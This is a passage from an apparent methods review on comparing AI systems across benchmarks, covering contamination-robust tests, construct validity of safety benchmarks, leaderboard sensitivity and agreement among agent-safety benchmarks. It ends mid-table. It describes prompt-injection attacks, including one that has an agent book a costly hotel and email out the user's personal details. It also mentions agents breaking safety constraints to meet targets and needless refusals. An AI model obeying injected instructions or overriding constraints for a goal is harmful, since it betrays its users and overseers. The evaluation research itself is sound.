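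Garces Arias and colleagues give two reasons to doubt i.i.d. sampling. The prompts came from two different collections, and the raters may have changed their standards as they went, for instance after reading an unusually good text. Neither problem fits the assumption that at most one prompt is contaminated. A drift in standards affects many of the 50 ratings slightly, and if one of the collections is unrepresentative, all its prompts are. The contamination model allows faults of any severity in up to k units. If even a mild fault affects the whole sample, k equals s and the test can never reject. The same problem arises with OpenML, because there is no reason to think that poorly tuned classifiers are limited to seven data sets.

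### Does the set contain the clean sample?

The robust test works only if the credal set around the observed results contains the results of the clean sample, the one the evaluator would have had without contamination. Otherwise, the worst case over the set doesn't cover them. *Robust Statistical Comparison* assumes that the set contains the clean sample, and its supplement derives the threshold from this without defending the assumption. The 2024 paper presents it as a consequence of limited contamination. If at most k of the s data sets are contaminated, Jansen and colleagues write, "We then know" that the clean sample belongs to the set.

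A small calculation, which they do not make, shows that the set need not contain the clean sample. In the example, an evaluator observes two results, a and b, where a has replaced a clean result c. One of the two units is contaminated, so g is 1/2. Every distribution in the set gives each event at least half of its observed probability. The observed probability of a is 1/2, so every distribution in the set gives it at least 1/4. In the clean sample {c, b}, a has probability 0, so that sample is outside the set. The sample {b}, which leaves out the contaminated unit, is outside the set for the same reason.

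The formula reverses the direction of Huber's model. Huber's contaminated distribution is a mixture of the clean distribution and something else, so it lies in a set around the clean one. Jansen and colleagues instead build the set around the contaminated distribution. Mixing more material into that distribution can reduce the weight of a bad benchmark but cannot remove it.

The error also changes the bounds in the running example. If one benchmark in eight is suspect, the contamination set allows A's average lead to fall to −0.099. But the suspect benchmark could be the first, on which A leads by 0.10, and the clean one in its place could have been a total defeat for A, a difference of −1. The average would then be

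(0.24 − 0.10 − 1)/8 = −0.108

where 0.24 is the sum of the eight observed differences. This is lower than anything in the set.

There is a set that does contain the clean sample. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Replacing k of s results changes the probability of any event by at most k/s, so the clean sample is always within that distance of the observed one. The threshold that follows is higher:

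1. With utilities between 0 and 1, replacing k results changes one system's average utility by at most k/s.
2. Each contaminated benchmark affects both systems, so d changes by at most 2k/s.
3. A reshuffle may distribute the 2k affected results unevenly between the two groups, but each still shifts the difference by at most 1/s, so d* also changes by at most 2k/s.
4. A reshuffle is therefore certain to count towards rejection if d* − d > 4k/s.

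This agrees with Schrab and Kim's general theory. *Iterative Exploration-Driven Sparse SDP Clustering via Thompson Sampling* (2025) applies their theorem to a statistic between 0 and 1 and raises the rejection threshold by 2r/n, where r is the number of corrupted observations in the pooled data and n is the size of the smaller group. With k contaminated benchmarks, r is 2k and n is s, so the correction is again 4k/s. The theorem limits the false positive rate for any corruption of up to r observations.

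For small k, the new threshold is about twice the old one, so the conclusions tolerate roughly half as much contamination. On OpenML, the rejection against elastic net held at a required gap of 0.19 and failed at the next step, 0.22. Under the new rule, three contaminated data sets require a gap of 0.15 and four require 0.20, so the SVM's place on the front survives three contaminated data sets, and possibly four, instead of seven. In the study of generated text, a single contaminated prompt now requires a gap of 0.08. The four weaker comparisons had margins between 0.041 and 0.083, so the conclusion may not survive even one contaminated prompt.

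### How much the correction matters

The threshold of 4k/s is sufficient but probably too strict. It allows for contamination that both lowers the observed d and raises every reshuffled value. One set of bad benchmarks can hardly do both, because reshuffling spreads the bad results over both groups, where their effects largely cancel.

The original threshold may still be adequate for a reason unrelated to the credal set. Replacing k benchmarks can lower the observed d by at most 2k/s, and the robust test rejects only if d is below −2k/(s − k), which is slightly further from zero. If the rival does dominate, contamination alone therefore cannot cause a rejection, because chance variation would also have to lower d. Chance has little effect in a large suite, so for any fixed share of contamination the false positive rate falls to zero as the suite grows. This is reassuring for 80 data sets,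 although it does not establish the exact error rate. It is less reassuring for 50 prompts with one suspect, because 2/49 is barely larger than 2/50. The reported tolerance of 7 is thus plausible, but the total-variation argument guarantees only 3 or 4.

Even that argument assumes that changing one benchmark leaves the utilities of all the other results unchanged. *Iterative Exploration-Driven Sparse SDP Clustering via Thompson Sampling* warns against rescaling data by their observed minimum and maximum for this reason, since one changed observation can then alter all the others. Similarly, replacing one data set can shift the boundaries of OpenML's time categories. In the linear program, the clean results might also have restricted the utilities differently than the observed ones do. An evaluator can prevent the shifting boundaries by fixing the categories in advance, and can avoid the problem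 with the linear program by using a family of utility functions that doesn't depend on the sample.

The contamination set around the observed suite exactly describes a different fault, in which every benchmark in the suite is sound but the suite omits a type of benchmark that makes up a share g of the population. The population is then a mixture of the part the suite covers, with weight 1 − g, and an unknown part, with weight g. Jansen and colleagues write down this mixture. If A's lead on the covered part were known to be exactly 0.03, its worst-case lead on the whole population would be (1 − g) × 0.03 − g, which reaches zero when g is about 0.029. An omission of about 3% could therefore cancel the lead if A failed and B succeeded on everything omitted.

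### Choosing k

Neither paper offers a way to decide how many benchmarks might be bad. Both plot the p-value against k and leave that judgment to the reader. An evaluator can sometimes narrow down the number by inspecting part of the suite. If 8 of 80 benchmarks had a leaked test set or a broken scorer, a thorough check of 25 chosen at random would have only a 0.04 probability of missing all of them. Finding no fault in the 25 would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 8 are faulty. But such a check can't identify a technically sound benchmark that is unlike the rest of the population unless someone has first defined the population.

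A bad benchmark can also hide a real difference, and the robust test doesn't help with that because it only makes rejection harder. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) gives bounds on the smallest share of observations whose replacement would reverse a test's decision, whether that was to reject or not. In the running example, the share is one in eight. If the difference on the last benchmark had been +0.05 instead of −0.08, the t statistic would have been 3.1 instead of 1.39, above the critical value of 2.365. So a single unrepresentative benchmark could be the reason A's lead is not significant.

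### Several sources with unknown weights

If the benchmarks come from a few known sources, the evaluator may be unsure how much weight to give each source, rather than whether a few units are bad. Chau and colleagues' credal two-sample tests address this kind of ignorance. In their example, a scientist wants to compare insulin levels in Germany and China but has data from only a few hospitals in each country and doesn't know how well any of them represents the population. The credal set for a country contains every weighted average of its hospitals' distributions.

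Chau and colleagues propose tests of four null hypotheses:

- a single distribution belongs to a credal set
- one credal set lies inside another
- two credal sets are equal
- two credal sets overlap

If the test rejects the last of these, no choice of weights can reconcile the two groups. The procedure uses part of the data to find the weights that bring the groups closest together, then runs a permutation test on the rest. Splitting the data in fixed proportions, such as half and half, can produce too many false positives, so the share used for the permutation test must depend on the sample size. The guarantees hold only for large samples, and a handful of benchmarks from each team would be too few.

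These tests also address a somewhat different question, because they detect any difference between two groups of distributions, not only one in favour of a particular system. They let each group have its own weights, which makes sense for hospitals in two countries, but two AI systems evaluated on the same benchmarks should have the same weights.

With shared weights, A's average lead across the population is a weighted average of its leads on the separate sources, so in the worst case it equals A's smallest lead on any source. A is therefore ahead under every choice of weights exactly when it is ahead on every source. An evaluator can establish this by testing each source separately at the 0.05 level and requiring all the tests to reject, as in the static test.

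Suppose one team wrote the first four benchmarks of the running example and another team wrote the last four. A's average lead is 0.078 on the first team's benchmarks and −0.018 on the second's. Leaving chance aside, A is safer overall if benchmarks like the first team's make up more than about 18% of the population, and B is safer if they make up less. This calculation applies only to populations that are mixtures of the two teams' work.

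## The view that benchmarks measure different things

The sampling view treats variation in A's true lead across benchmarks (τ²) as noise. Measurement researchers object that much of this variation may arise because the benchmarks measure different things. If one benchmark measures whether a system helps with fraud and another measures whether it protects personal data, there is no reason to expect A's lead to be the same on both. A large model-by-benchmark interaction, such as the one Gringras estimated, is consistent with either view.

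Suppose that the first five benchmarks of the running example measure how reliably a system refuses harmful requests, and the last three measure how well it avoids refusing harmless ones. A leads by an average of 0.068 on the first five and trails by an average of 0.033 on the last three. A therefore leads on average over a whole population of benchmarks only if tests of harmful requests make up more than about a third of it. The mix among existing benchmarks reflects what researchers found interesting or easy to test, which has little to do with how much each kind of failure matters.

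This can happen even if all eight benchmarks are sound. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) notes that valid tests of AI agents can disagree when they measure different behaviours.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a related point with a hypothetical medical trial that compares the share of patients who survive three years on the standard treatment with the share who survive two years on a new one. A larger trial could make the difference more statistically significant, but it would not make the comparison more meaningful. Systems A and B take the same tests, so comparing them on any one benchmark avoids this problem, but averaging across benchmarks still needs a justification.

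### Construct validity

A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence in a person or safety in a language model. Researchers infer it from what they can observe, and construct validity is the extent to which their measurements reflect it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish four levels of measurement: a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting numbers. To measure how much of a system's output demeans social groups, for example, an evaluator has to choose the groups, define demeaning text through patterns such as comparing people to animals, and have annotators or a classifier count them.

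Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from a concept to an instrument for measuring it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping, came with only loose definitions of a stereotype, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. Some disagreement about what counts as a stereotype may be legitimate. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a benchmark developer pointed out that stereotypes in Western countries may differ from those elsewhere, and some developers saw low agreement between human raters as a feature of the task.

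A more optimistic argument is that errors cancel out. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests that even if every mathematics benchmark has faults, combining many of them should give a better estimate of mathematical ability, by the law of large numbers. This requires the errors to be independent and the benchmarks to measure the same ability, so it fails if they share a fault, such as a judge with odd standards, or measure different things.

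To check whether psychological tests measure different traits, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing the correlations. Strong correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods are evidence of convergent validity, and weaker correlations between measurements of different traits are evidence of discriminant validity. In particular, measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.

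1934 data on schoolchildren fail this test badly. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only at 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures typical of research on individual differences. They call every test a "trait-method unit" because its scores reflect both the trait it is meant to measure and the method it uses. In their terms, reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible, so a narrow confidence interval is evidence only of reliability.

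### Swapping the prompts and the scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect them to measure the same thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scorer, which gave 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models on them. Four were ordinary chat models, three were versions altered to stop them refusing, and six were models that developers had trained further, some of them for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers, so differences between scorers can't come from chance variation in the responses.

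The benchmarks' scorers apply different standards. HarmEval measures whether a response raises an ethical concern, HEx-PHI how far it violates a policy, and JailbreakBench whether it contains specific harmful details. StrongREJECT's score is based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe and so hardly distinguishes the models, which is why Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their rankings.

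Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much each model's rate of unsafe responses varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompt set and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. This suggests that the scorer matters more than the prompts, but the evidence is thin. Swapping scorers had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.05, where a two-sided test would give about 0.10. The test also treats the models as independent, although several are variants of Llama. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". They also didn't vary the judge model, the rubric and the threshold separately, so the experiment can't show which part of a scorer is responsible.

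Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest models, and two of the models altered to stop refusals were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more. WiroAI-Finance spanned nine places across the combinations, and two other specialized models spanned six. Evaluators most need a ranking for these middle models. But models with similar scores would also change places if the benchmarks measured one construct with some random error, so the unstable middle ranks don't show which view is right.

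The comparison by harm category is more informative. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated categories as traits and benchmarks as methods. For each category, the convergent correlation compares the models' rankings on different benchmarks. The discriminant correlation compares the ranking in that category with the rankings in other categories of the same benchmark. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

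| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
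| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The convergent correlation is higher in the first four of the ten categories, but three of those four margins are below 0.01. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the first seven rows are practically ties. In six of them, the benchmarks rank the models in much the same order, which is evidence against the view that safety benchmarks have nothing in common. The categories aren't clearly distinct, since a model that helps with fraud tends to help with malware too. The altered models probably raise all these correlations by widening the range of behaviour.

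The last three rows support the measurement researchers. A model's privacy rank on one benchmark poorly predicts its privacy rank on another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most and found that many were borderline, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalized any substantial explanation, while others penalized only step-by-step detail. Drawing more benchmarks from the same population would not resolve whether an explanation counts as harm.

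They also call this analysis exploratory, because they matched the categories by name, and prompts in categories with the same name may not concern the same harm.

### Judge wording and ambiguous labels

How a scorer is prompted can also affect results, even when the definition of harm stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, grade them under 12 different prompts. The prompts shared a definition of harm but differed in their wording, in whether the judge assessed a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it was told to act as an expert. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and changing only the wording moved it by as much as 20.1 percentage points.

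The rankings changed less. Zhang compared them with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The mean was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. Six models make 15 pairs, so the rankings from two prompts differed on slightly less than one pair on average. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every prompt, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 often changed places. In a second experiment with three judges, the mean fell to 0.74, but Zhang gave different judges different prompts, so the effects of judge and wording are hard to separate.

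An evaluator can reasonably treat such wordings as a sample and average over several of them. Messing does this, provided all the variants measure the same construct. The scorers of HarmEval and JailbreakBench don't, because a response can raise an ethical concern without containing any specific harmful detail.

Even in Zhang's experiment, a disputed definition of harm probably caused much of the variation in the harmful rate. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang suggests that people can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Without human labels to show which prompt is right, Zhang concludes only that the benchmark is under-specified, not that it is inaccurate.

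Evaluators also choose how to turn the judge's verdicts into scores. HELM Safety gives a harmful response 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) studied 26 small models on five benchmark suites. Small models sometimes answer harmful requests with gibberish, which should score 1 if safety means not giving harmful help, but 0 if it means recognizing a harmful request and declining it.

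Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings from the same responses and judge's labels, scoring ambiguous responses as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 instead of 0.5, or leaving them out. They tested the effect on 16 of the models, with GPT-4o as the judge. On HarmBench, 55% of the responses were ambiguous, and a model's best and worst ranks differed by 7.44 places on average. On Simple Safety Tests, which consists of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, 6% were ambiguous and the average difference was 0.75 places.

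Ambiguous labels were more common on prompts that drew less fluent answers, so the scores partly reflect how well a model writes. The problem is milder for larger models, which received far fewer such labels on AirBench, one of the five suites. Readers may not notice these choices because scores with the same familiar name often come from different judges and different ways of combining results, as *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) found in a catalogue of safety benchmarks.

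### Correlations across 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to a much larger collection. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They excluded eight benchmarks that separated the models too little or gave unreliable rankings, and correlated the rankings on the other 48.

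Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were frequently close to zero or negative. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to make more needless refusals.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) averages scores from two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with scores from OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for needless refusal. The mean correlation between the three is −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes them correlate more positively, but it also gives models credit for refusing harmless requests. The new average is more coherent because it measures how readily a model refuses, which isn't the same as safety.

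Desai and colleagues also found that the method of testing strongly affects how benchmarks correlate. They estimated how well sharing a concept and sharing a format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, each predict the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient for sharing a format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. This weakens Kearns's hope that errors cancel out, because adding benchmarks with the same format doesn't remove the influence of that format.

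Some benchmarks may have the wrong label. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions such as whether Maria or John is strong, given only that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

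Strong correlations may reflect general ability rather than a shared construct, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this influence. Kearns found that the main factor behind scores on a large leaderboard was apparently a stand-in for model size. Weak correlations don't prove that a benchmark is badly made. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another, and the total is still useful because each sign bears on the baby's condition.

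An average of safety benchmarks can also have a clear meaning if someone states its purpose and defends the choice of components and weights. But that meaning depends on the particular components, just as a total of five other signs drawn at random would not be an Apgar score. Such an average therefore fits the view that the suite itself is the target.

### Staying within one category

Someone who wants to keep the sampling view can narrow the population, for instance to benchmarks that test whether a system gives usable help with fraud. For tests in which people try to get harmful responses out of a system, Chouldechova and colleagues propose that the evaluator specify what counts as a harmful response, how often each kind of request occurs, and the conditions of the attack.

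Narrowing the population may also make the result more precise. On the first five benchmarks of the running example, A's lead of 0.068 has a t-test interval from 0.032 to 0.104, which excludes zero even though the sample is smaller. The Wilcoxon test, however, can't reach significance with only five benchmarks. The example is also too tidy, since A wins on all five and on none of the others. A real evaluator would have to sort the benchmarks before seeing the scores.

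An evaluator who takes this view can claim that A is better at refusing harmful requests, but not that A is safer. Benchmarks with the same label may also measure different things, as the privacy results show. Even a single benchmark may measure several things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found that a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could not explain models' responses to HarmBench.

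Someone therefore has to decide which prompts and scorers belong in the population. Kishore calls the choice of admissible prompts a substantive decision, not a technical one. Random sampling can support a claim about the chosen population, but it can't show that the choice was right.

### One measure for each construct

An evaluator can also score each construct separately and compare systems on all the constructs at once, as generalized stochastic dominance does with safety and helpfulness. This avoids averaging refusal with needless refusal. But the dominance test described earlier requires a score on every measure from every benchmark, and a fraud benchmark doesn't measure privacy. One solution is to test each construct on its own sample of benchmarks and conclude that system A dominates only if it is significantly better on every construct.

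Another approach is to take several measures from each benchmark. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's design, each prompt set could count as one benchmark, and the four scorers that distinguish between models could supply four measures. A would have to do at least as well as B on average under every scorer, so nobody would have to decide whether an explanation without practical detail counts as harm. However, five prompt sets would be a very small sample.

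Keeping the constructs separate means giving up a single ranking. If systems that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, few systems will do better than another on both measures. Splitting the benchmarks by construct also leaves less data for each one. In the running example, the comparison of needless refusals would use three benchmarks, and the interval for A's lead would run from −0.137 to 0.070.

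The evaluator still has to choose the constructs, and each measure has to be valid. If BBQ accuracy were the measure of bias, one system could score higher than another by reasoning better, without being any less biased.

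## How far rankings move when the benchmarks change

Treating a suite as a complete target, a random sample or a set of different instruments leads to different conclusions only when changing the benchmarks changes the ranking, and then it matters how the ranking changes. If each benchmark gives a noisy version of one common order, a larger sample will reveal that order, as it should under the sampling view. If there is no common order, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of an average that may not describe any particular benchmark.

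### Six capability benchmarks and 4,576 models

The Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face, covered six capability benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 subjects). *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) recalculated the ranking for 4,576 models with different selections and weights of these benchmarks.

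Dropping MMLU-Pro barely changed the overall ranking. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.946, so only about 2.7% of model pairs changed order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the top model fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Thousands of models have such similar scores that a tiny change in the average can move a model a hundred places.

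MMLU-Pro was also the benchmark that added the least information. Its rank correlation with BBH was 0.96, so the leaderboard counted nearly the same result twice. To measure such overlap across a whole suite, Sha and Zhao split the variation in scores into uncorrelated directions, called principal components. If λᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

effective dimensionality = 1 / Σλᵢ²

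The effective number of dimensions is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if it is split equally among six. For the leaderboard it was 1.7, because a single direction accounted for about 76% of the variance. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the figure by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30.

Smaller suites moved the ranking further. The last column follows from tau, leaving ties aside.

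| Suite | Tau with the full ranking | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.946 | 2.7% |
| IFEval, BBH, MATH, MMLU-Pro (closest four) | 0.943 | 2.9% |
| IFEval, MATH, MuSR | 0.837 | 8.2% |
| The four that agree least with the full ranking | 0.764 | 11.8% |

Sha and Zhao chose the suite of three because its benchmarks overlap little, and only five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten under it. The four benchmarks that come closest to the full ranking include both BBH and MMLU-Pro, which are near-duplicates. The full ranking counts their shared signal twice, and a subset can best reproduce it by doing the same. A subset can therefore agree closely with a full suite without being well balanced.

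Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. When every set of weights was equally probable, the leader changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, typically within about five percentage points of one sixth, the leader changed in 12% of draws. When they let one or two benchmarks dominate, it changed in 63%. The 38% therefore partly depends on an assumption about how unequal reasonable weights might be.

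First place is also fragile in a field this large, because a leader among 4,576 models nearly always has close rivals. In TraceDance, with only nine models and 107 benchmarks, resampling the benchmarks left the same model first 99.9% of the time. For someone choosing between two given models, the share of pairs that change places is more useful, and on the leaderboard it was small. But those pairs are mostly close ones, and people seldom need a leaderboard to tell a very good model from a poor one.

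### Agreement depends on which models take part

Almost any capability benchmark will give similar rankings for a set of models that ranges from tiny to very large, because the large models do better at nearly everything. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and calculated the effective dimensionality for groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest, so the six benchmarks gave more varied information about the leading models than about those just below them.

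MATH and MuSR are an extreme case. Their rank correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. Allowing for model size barely changed the negative correlation, and among the 111 models in that subset with 14 to 35 billion parameters, it was −0.68. Whether the two benchmarks support a common ranking therefore depends on which models are compared.

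A negative correlation limits what any average can tell us. Take two benchmarks with correlation ρ and standardize their scores, so that each has a variance of 1. Their sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ and a covariance of 1 + ρ with each benchmark, so its correlation with each one is

√((1 + ρ)/2)

Equal weights give the average the highest correlation it can have with both benchmarks at once, because changing the weights raises its correlation with one and lowers it with the other. When the correlation between the two benchmarks is ρ = −0.64, the average has a correlation of 0.42 with each. When ρ = 0.96, that rises to 0.99, so the average loses almost no information about either benchmark.

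Given these results, treating the benchmark suite as fixed is fairly harmless when comparing a broad field of models, because most capability suites would order most pairs the same way. The results are also consistent with treating the suite as a sample, though near-duplicate benchmarks don't count as independent draws. Anyone claiming that one of the leading models ranks first has to name the benchmarks and their weights.

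### Twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for safety, using four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety constraints to reach a performance target. The table gives the share of cases that Li and colleagues report as unsafe.

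| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
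| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on ODCV-Bench and ties for the worst on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 has the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues summarize the agreement with Kendall's W. If m benchmarks rank n models, one adds up each model's ranks and calculates S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

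W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model's ranks add up to the same total. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, and describe the rankings as essentially unrelated.

Unrelated rankings would on average give a higher W than that. Without ties, the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is

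(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Independent rankings have an average correlation of 0, which corresponds to W = 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2, more than halfway to −1/3, the lowest average possible with four rankings. Random rankings would give a W this low only about 6% of the time. Taken at face value, the result means that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank low on another, so an evaluator who samples from such benchmarks would have no common order to find.

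The published scores don't quite support this. Recalculating W from the rounded table gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, and an average pairwise correlation of about −0.02. The difference may come from how the calculation handled ties, since ten of the eleven models share the same InjecAgent score. On these figures, the rankings are unrelated rather than opposed. One of the columns has a more serious problem.

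### A probable reversal in the AgentDojo column

According to the AgentDojo column, almost every attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded. Li and colleagues calculated this success rate as 1 minus "security". *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines a security function that checks whether the attacker's goal has been met. If the recorded value is 1 when the attacker succeeds, then 1 minus its average is the share of attacks that *failed*, and a score of 1.00 means no attack worked.

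Li and colleagues' tests include a task set called "workspace plus", which also appears in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version for a widely used evaluation library. That version's documentation doesn't make clear whether a higher security score is better or worse. It describes security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite.

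Other measurements make a true rate of 100% hard to believe. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and one attack, which required booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal details, never worked on GPT-4o. Inspect Evals reports attack success rates of 31.4% for GPT-4o and 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that AgentDojo attacks with a fixed goal succeeded on the first attempt 0.0% to 2.2% of the time. On a different set of injection tests, involving legal documents, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found success rates of 9.5% and 12.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the agent software, but about 58% against GPT-5.4. In Li and colleagues' own data, none of the 50 InjecAgent attacks worked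 on any of the three models.

Li and colleagues considered whether the 1.00 scores were an artefact. They argue that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including the attacker's, and point out that four of AgentDojo's five groups of tasks rank the models similarly. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weak models fail to complete the attacker's task. But the agreement between groups is not evidence that the scores have the right sign, because a reversed sign would reverse the ranking in every group.

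The reversal would still leave some results unexplained. It would put the attack success rate against Llama 4 Maverick at 8%, though this model did by far the worst on InjecAgent, and the rate against Grok 4.20 at 60%, though only one in 50 InjecAgent attacks worked on it. Such differences are possible because the two benchmarks use different attacks and tasks. A reversal is still likely, and the individual test records could show whether it happened.

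Reversing the AgentDojo column would change the study's result from no apparent agreement between safety benchmarks to moderate agreement. W rises to 0.45, or 0.56 with the correction for ties, and the average pairwise correlation rises to about 0.46. The p-value, using the tie-corrected W, falls to roughly 0.01. The strongest relationship that Li and colleagues found between two benchmarks, a tau of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, becomes +0.53.

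### One extreme model and many close ones

Most of that agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the 11 models on every benchmark. The other ten models all have the same InjecAgent score, so only three benchmarks can rank them. The average correlation between those three benchmarks is about 0.21 across the ten models. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench correlate at 0.50, but AgentHarm correlates with each of them at less than 0.1. With ten models, chance often produces correlations of 0.3 in either direction, so even 0.50 is weak evidence that two benchmarks agree.

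Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined each of five prompt sets with each of five scorers and found a similar pattern, in which the highest- and lowest-ranked models kept their places and the middle ones moved. Chance may again explain much of the movement in the middle. Li and colleagues gave each model 50 AgentHarm requests, so scores of 0.04 and 0.12 represent two and six unsafe results. Noise of this size pulls rank correlations towards zero even when the true rankings agree.

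Rankings can also move within one benchmark when the attacker's goal changes. *On Task, Off Track* compares first-attempt attack success rates on AgentDojo for fixed goals and for goals closer to the user's own task, where the attack tries to produce an incorrect result.

| Model | Fixed goal | Goal close to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% |
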